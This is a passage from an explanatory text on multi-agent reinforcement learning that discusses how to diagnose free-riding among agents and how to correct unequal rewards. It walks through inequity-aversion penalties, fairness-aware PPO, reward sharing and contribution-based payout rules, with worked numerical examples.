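In the group with three producers and seven scroungers, all ten agents earn 2, so their rewards don't distinguish the two roles. Removing an agent can help, because the others' rewards should fall if that agent was supplying something they used. The table shows what happens to the remaining nine if one agent is removed and the rest behave as before.

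| Agent removed | Average of each remaining producer | Average of each remaining scrounger |
|---|---|---|
| A producer whose finds nobody else would make | 2 | 1.33 |
| A producer whose finds the others would make anyway | 3 | 2 |
| A scrounger | 2.10 | 2.29 |

In the first row, a patch turns up in only two rounds out of three, and the scroungers lose a third of their income. In the second row, the producers competed for the same patches, so the missing producer had not added any food. Removing a scrounger helps everyone. The effect in the first row also appears in *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, a model of coho salmon in which the average payoff to both tactics falls as fewer fish make prey available to the group.

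Retraining the others after removing a producer can reverse the result. A scrounger can raise its reward from 1.33 to 2.10 by taking over the search, which leaves three producers and six scroungers, all earning more than 2. The removed agent then looks like a burden, even though it was supplying food, because the group could replace it.

Even with frozen policies, a fall in the others' rewards after an agent is removed doesn't show what that agent supplied. It may have found food, or it may have cleared gaps along the way. To test for exploration, researchers can leave the agent in place and prevent the others from seeing or joining its finds. If the others' rewards fall about as much as when the agent is removed, they probably depended on its discoveries.

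The test can also miss a real contribution if it is run too late. Once all five foragers know that the valley is rich, removing the one that discovered it doesn't lower the others' rewards. Trained agents may also have already learned to use what an explorer found, so one also has to retrain the group from the start without the explorer and compare the others' rewards over all of training.

If discoveries stay private, risk-taking does not benefit the others. A forager that finds a rich valley and hides it may earn 16 while the others earn 10, and removing that forager leaves them at 10. Scroungers also get nothing if the finder eats the whole patch before they arrive. Removing the finder then leaves the others' rewards unchanged, or raises them if they would have found the patch themselves.

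The high earners in the burning forest are closer to this last case. An agent there eats all of each fruit, and independent learners don't learn from a neighbour's success. Unless the high earners also cleared gaps as they moved, their risk-taking probably gave the others little to free-ride on.

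## Deciding whether to correct the inequality

After the checks, a designer can leave the inequality alone, share rewards, penalise inequality, reward agents for maintaining the resource, or make them bear the losses they cause. The choice depends on the results of the checks and on why unequal rewards would be a problem.

### Why unequal rewards might matter

On one view, inequality matters only as a sign of exploitation, which it often is among agents with the same abilities and opportunities. For example, when one of five foragers stopped clearing gaps, it earned 4 while the others earned 1. If the checks find no exploitation, then on this view nothing needs correcting.

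Unequal rewards may also come from differences in behaviour that help the team. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) proves that whether a team gains from these differences depends on the curvature of the functions that turn efforts into reward. Suppose a farm needs both watering and weeding, and the harvest equals the smaller of the two outputs. Two agents have one unit of effort each. If an agent's output is the square of its effort, two specialists harvest 1, while two agents that split their time equally harvest 0.5. If output is the square root of effort, the specialists still harvest 1, but the agents that split their time harvest 1.41. Even where specialists do better, they could still receive equal rewards, so this is a stronger reason to keep different roles than to keep unequal rewards.

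A third view is that inequality can be unfair even when it harms nobody. An agent that became rich because it happened to train near ripe trees did nothing to earn its lead. How much this matters depends on what the rewards represent. If they are only a training signal, it is hard to say who is wronged, but if they represent fish, money or medical care, the people at the bottom have a complaint. The difficulty with this view is that it implies destroying the richest agent's fruit would be an improvement in one respect, even though nobody would gain.

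### Penalising inequality in Cleanup and Harvest

The best-known attempt to train agents to dislike inequality is by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its adjusted reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

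The α term penalises an agent for being behind others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and the β term penalises it for being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion). Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. If four agents earn 10 and a fifth earns 40, these weights reduce the fifth agent's reward by 1.5, to 38.5, and each other agent's reward by 37.5, to −27.5.

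Agents in a longer game collect rewards at different moments, so the researchers compare running totals that fade over time:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. A small β can still have a large effect because each apple stays in the total for a while. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, the values in *Fairness over Equality*, an apple's contributions to the total add up to 9.2 as it fades. An agent already ahead of everyone therefore loses 0.46 of each apple's reward to the penalty.

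Hughes and colleagues tested the formula in two games with five agents each. Cleanup is the river-cleaning game described earlier. At each step, new waste has a 50% chance of appearing, until waste covers 40% of the river. An episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so the agents can't eat until at least one of them cleans. Harvest is a version of the orchard game, in which an apple has at most a 5% chance of regrowing per step. In both games an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

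| Kind of aversion | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| To being ahead | large improvement when all five agents had it | small improvement when all five agents had it |
| To being behind | no improvement | large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. The work still remained unequal, with two of the five agents doing a lot of cleaning. Aversion to being behind didn't help because fining an agent does not teach it to clean.

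In Harvest, which requires restraint, an agent that disliked earning less than others fined those that took too much. This kept the orchard productive, but the fines cancelled much of the gain. Each successful fine destroyed 51 units of reward, the equivalent of 51 apples.

In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. They conclude that the penalties work largely as an early warning, since the damage from dirty water or a stripped orchard comes long after the agents collect the apples. The experiments show that penalising inequality can help agents learn to cooperate, but not that equal rewards are good in themselves.

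Agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, so the method works only if most of the group shares this aversion. Each agent also has to know the others' rewards, a requirement that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to remove.

Aversion to being behind can also be purely destructive. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all remaining apples from the richer agent's room. Ordinary learners did not press it, but those averse to being behind did, although it brought them no apples.

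### When a penalty stops risk-takers

A penalty can reduce the top rewards without helping anyone, even if no agent attacks another. Suppose 27 of 30 foragers stay near home and earn 10 in every episode. The other three roam over ground that nobody else uses. As in the earlier example, each roamer has a 20% chance of fire in an episode and earns −60 if there is one and 40 if not, an average of 20. The roamers do their share of the upkeep and bear their own losses.

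The designer now penalises agents for being ahead in each episode, with β at 0.5 and α at 0. Consider a roamer whose 29 neighbours all stay home. In a good episode it is 30 ahead of them and loses 15 to the penalty. This happens 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 12, which lowers the value of roaming from 20 to 8. Staying home is worth 10, so the agent learns to stop roaming. (With two other roamers in the group, the values are 8.3 and 9.5, and it still stops.)

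| Policy | Average of each of the three | Average of each of the other 27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 | 10 | 330 |
| Penalty for being ahead | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| Transfer of a fifth of earnings above 10 | 15.2 | 10.53 | 330 |

The penalty makes rewards perfectly equal, but it lowers the total reward by 9% and doesn't benefit the worst-off agents. With the transfer, roaming is still worthwhile and the other agents gain a little.

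A forager that earned a steady 20 would lose only 5 to the same penalty and would carry on. Both agents have the same average, but the penalty is harder on the risk-taker because it reduces the reward from good episodes without making up for bad ones. Penalising agents for being behind would also deter roaming, since a burned roamer is 70 behind everyone else. A designer who wants to penalise lasting inequality without punishing risk should compare averages over many episodes. The roamer would then be 10 ahead and lose 5, like the steady forager.

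### Unequal opportunities

The formula also misleads when agents get different rewards for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first-time offender stays silent and the other betrays him, he gets three years and his betrayer gets five, so comparing their sentences makes the betrayed prisoner seem to have an unfair advantage.

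The researchers tested what this does to learning agents in a version of Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The penalty weights were 3 for being behind and 0.05 for being ahead. If every agent eats an apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent earns 0.05 per step from apples, but its penalty for being behind is about 1.5 per step, 30 times as much. A high-reward agent earns 0.15 per step and loses about 0.03 to the penalty for being ahead.

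In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because a low-reward agent would still have narrowed the gap by eating an apple. Perhaps the penalty, which depended mostly on what the other agents ate, made it too hard for the low-reward agents to learn from their own actions.

A second method, social value orientation, created a different problem by making it worthwhile to attack a cooperating neighbour. It penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own departs from a target, in this case equality. Both types of agent fired their time-out beams about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time removed from the game. The researchers infer that low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap.

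*Fairness over Equality* makes three corrections:

- It compares each agent with its own range. An agent's running total e becomes (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min), where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest totals it has had so far. With the same rescaling, the betrayed prisoner scores 0 and the betrayer scores 1.
- It gives agents with more influence a stronger penalty. In Harvest, the multiplier was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones.
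- It uses local information. An agent sees how well its visible neighbours are doing and gets their most recent estimates for agents out of sight.

With these changes, both types of agent harvested, fired less and left more apples to regrow. The corrections also helped in a two-agent game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. The high-reward agent earned 1.5 per coin and lost 3 when the other took one of its coins, while the low-reward agent earned 0.5 and lost 1. Agents that picked up coins regardless of colour therefore averaged zero. The ordinary inequality penalty produced some cooperation, but with the corrections both agents learned faster and took only their own coins.

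The researchers repeated each experiment ten times but always applied all three corrections together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. They also chose the multipliers by hand. The corrections don't equalise income. According to *Fairness over Equality*, the rescaling leaves the agents' actual rewards unchanged, so a high-reward agent still earns three times as much from the same harvest. Someone who thinks that gap is unfair in itself would still want a transfer.

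### What fairness costs in efficiency

In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise inequality between groups instead of between individuals. Their method, Fair-PPO, modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO) by penalising the difference in average reward between agents with and without some disadvantage, such as slow movement. One part of the penalty is based on rewards already received and the other on expected future rewards.

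They tested it in a simulated hospital with 300 patients arriving each day, some of whom needed an escort to move around. Three learning agents assigned escorts, chose wards and moved doctors. The table compares two settings of Fair-PPO with ordinary PPO and with SOTO, an earlier fairness method.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward between patient groups | Wait for an escort (minutes) |
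|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, mild effect | 105.84 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 4.51 |

Reducing the gap by 3% had almost no downside, but reducing it by 22% meant treating 35% fewer patients. The patients who needed escorts also waited slightly longer than under PPO, so the smaller gap may not have made them better off. The comparison omits their average reward, which would settle this.

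How many fewer patients a fairer policy treats also depends on the policy it is compared with. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, with a gap only a third larger. The policy with the smallest gap treated 71% fewer patients than SOTO.

Equality between groups can also hide inequality within them. In a version of the berry-planting game, half of the agents were slow and could move only every other turn. Another earlier method, FEN, had the smallest difference between slow and fast agents, but it also had the lowest average reward and the worst Gini coefficient for the whole population. Its agents had learned to eat berries until none were left.

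### Sharing rewards

Sharing rewards gives agents a stake in one another's success. In the simplest version, which *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses as one of its baselines, every agent receives the group's average reward. This removes the advantage of taking a neighbour's fruit. But in a group of 30, an agent that eats a fruit worth 1 gets only a thirtieth of that reward, and nearly all of what it receives comes from what others do.

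Hughes and colleagues argue against this approach because agents receive rewards they had no part in producing, which makes learning harder as the group grows. Agents trained this way may also adapt too closely to their particular teammates, and a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards.

In earlier examples, a shared reward led swarms of language models to send the messages their teammates needed, but it also let a reasoner leave the work to its planner. Sharing rewards therefore suits groups in which necessary work brings no individual benefit to the agent that does it, provided that someone checks for idling.

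### Paying for upkeep

Another option is to make an agent's income depend on what it contributes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested this with people. Four players shared a pool that started with 200 units, its maximum. In each round, a rule divided the pool among them, and each player chose how much to return and how much to keep. Whatever they returned grew by 40%. With R units in the pool and cᵢ the amount player i returned in the previous round, player i received

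w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc

The shares are equal when w is 1, proportional to contributions when w is 0, and a mixture of the two when w is 0.5.

The growth rate explains why equal shares encourage free-riding. If a player keeps 10 more units, the next pool is 14 units smaller, as long as the pool is below its maximum. Under equal shares the player loses only a quarter of this, or 3.5 units. Under proportional shares it loses all 14, because each player gets back 1.4 times what it returned.

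The fourth rule came from an AI planner, which the researchers trained on simulated players to maximise the total that players kept. Forty groups played under each rule for up to 40 rounds.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games with all four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
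| Learned | 65% | over a third | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares most often led to collapse, and rewards were similar mainly because everyone had earned little. Proportional shares kept more games going but drove players out, often until only one was left. Anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on, and players with small shares had little to return.

The learned rule produced about two and a half times the earnings of the proportional rule. It also excluded players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer. When the pool was low, it favoured those who contributed, and when the pool was full, it shared more equally.

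Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule with the same pattern, setting w to (R/200)²². It divides a full pool of 200 units equally, but the part divided equally falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180. Players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned one, with a lower Gini coefficient. They later earned more under a retrained planner than under the simple rule, but less equally. They judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played under it again. This supports the view that people can object to inequality even when it comes with a higher total.

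Learning agents might respond differently from the players, because the researchers explained the simple rule to the players, while an agent would have to discover it by trial and error. A designer also has to choose carefully what to reward. Rewarding foragers for every tree they cut would encourage needless cutting, so the reward should depend on how many gaps they reopen.

### Charging agents for the losses they cause

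For over-use and shared losses, the corresponding response is a charge equal to the harm. In the earlier example where all 30 foragers share the damage from a fire, this charge would make roaming unprofitable at a 35% chance of fire, when the gamble is harmful, but not at 20%, when it is worthwhile.

The closest experimental evidence, though indirect, comes from the fines in Harvest. Agents fined one another at a fixed rate unrelated to the damage, and no agent received the fines. A charge transferred to the harmed agents would discourage the harm without destroying reward, but it requires a reliable estimate of the harm, which a replacement test can provide only after many episodes.

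### When inequality makes the group fail

Inequality can stop a group from reaching a common goal, even though Koster and colleagues' results may seem to favour unequal incomes. In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) gave the richest fifth of 200 learners half of the wealth. The learners played the collective-risk dilemma in random groups of six, and each learner gave either a tenth of its wealth or nothing. The target was the amount that three learners with average wealth would contribute together.

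A rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target and a poor agent's covers 21%. About a quarter of the groups contain no rich agent, and these need five of their six members to contribute. If every agent contributes 62% of the time, groups reach the target 85% of the time when wealth is equal but only 63% of the time when it is unequal.

A longer study by Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality*, found that equal and unequal populations contributed similar total amounts, but the unequal ones failed up to twice as often. The extra losses fell on the poor, so the disasters widened the gap between rich and poor. But the result depends on group size. As groups grew from two members to twenty, the equal population's success rate fell from 85% to about 40%, while the unequal population's stayed near 50%; larger groups are less likely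 to consist only of poor agents.

These findings are compatible with the pool experiment because the two studies equalise different things. Koster and colleagues' equal rule gave players the same income in every round, whatever they had contributed. Merhej and colleagues compared agents that started with equal or unequal wealth, and in both cases an agent that contributed nothing kept its money. A designer can therefore equalise what agents start with and still reward what they contribute. However, a researcher interviewed by Nautilus about another public goods experiment says that equal endowments work best when players are otherwise alike, but that moderate inequality can help when some players' contributions are more productive.

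The argument applies only where wealth enables agents to contribute. In the burning forest, an agent with a lot of fruit can't use it to clear more gaps, so taking some of its fruit away would not improve the upkeep.

### Matching the response to the diagnosis

| What the checks found | Response | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The top places rotate | Leave the inequality alone | Rewards even out over many episodes |
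| A lasting high earner harms nobody, does its share and bears its own losses | Leave it alone, or transfer part of its gain | In the roaming example, a penalty lowered the total and helped nobody |
| An agent over-uses the resource or passes its losses to others | Charge it for the harm | Hughes and colleagues: fines kept the orchard productive, at a high cost |
| A few agents free-ride on upkeep | Pay for upkeep, and let excluded agents return | Koster and colleagues: temporary exclusion worked better than permanent exclusion |
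| Almost nobody does the upkeep | Share rewards, or penalise being ahead | Hughes and colleagues: agents averse to being ahead cleaned more |
| Some agents get less for the same behaviour | Compare each agent with its own range | *Fairness over Equality*: raw equality led agents to stop or attack |
| Poor agents can't contribute enough to reach a common target | Equalise starting resources | Merhej and colleagues: success fell from 85% to 63% with unequal wealth |

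Only part of an agent's lead may need correcting. If a forager takes risks by roaming but also skips its upkeep work, penalizing it for the skipped work would correct the free-riding and preserve the reward for risk. Penalizing it for its whole lead could also stop it from roaming.

Any correction changes what the agents learn, so the designer has to retrain the group before judging the correction. In the worked example, the penalty changes only the training signal, so the roamers would at first keep their old policies and look no worse off. The lost fruit would show up only after they had learned to stay home. After retraining, the reward of the worst-off agents and the group's total reward are better guides than the Gini coefficient, which would have fallen to zero in that example despite the lost fruit.
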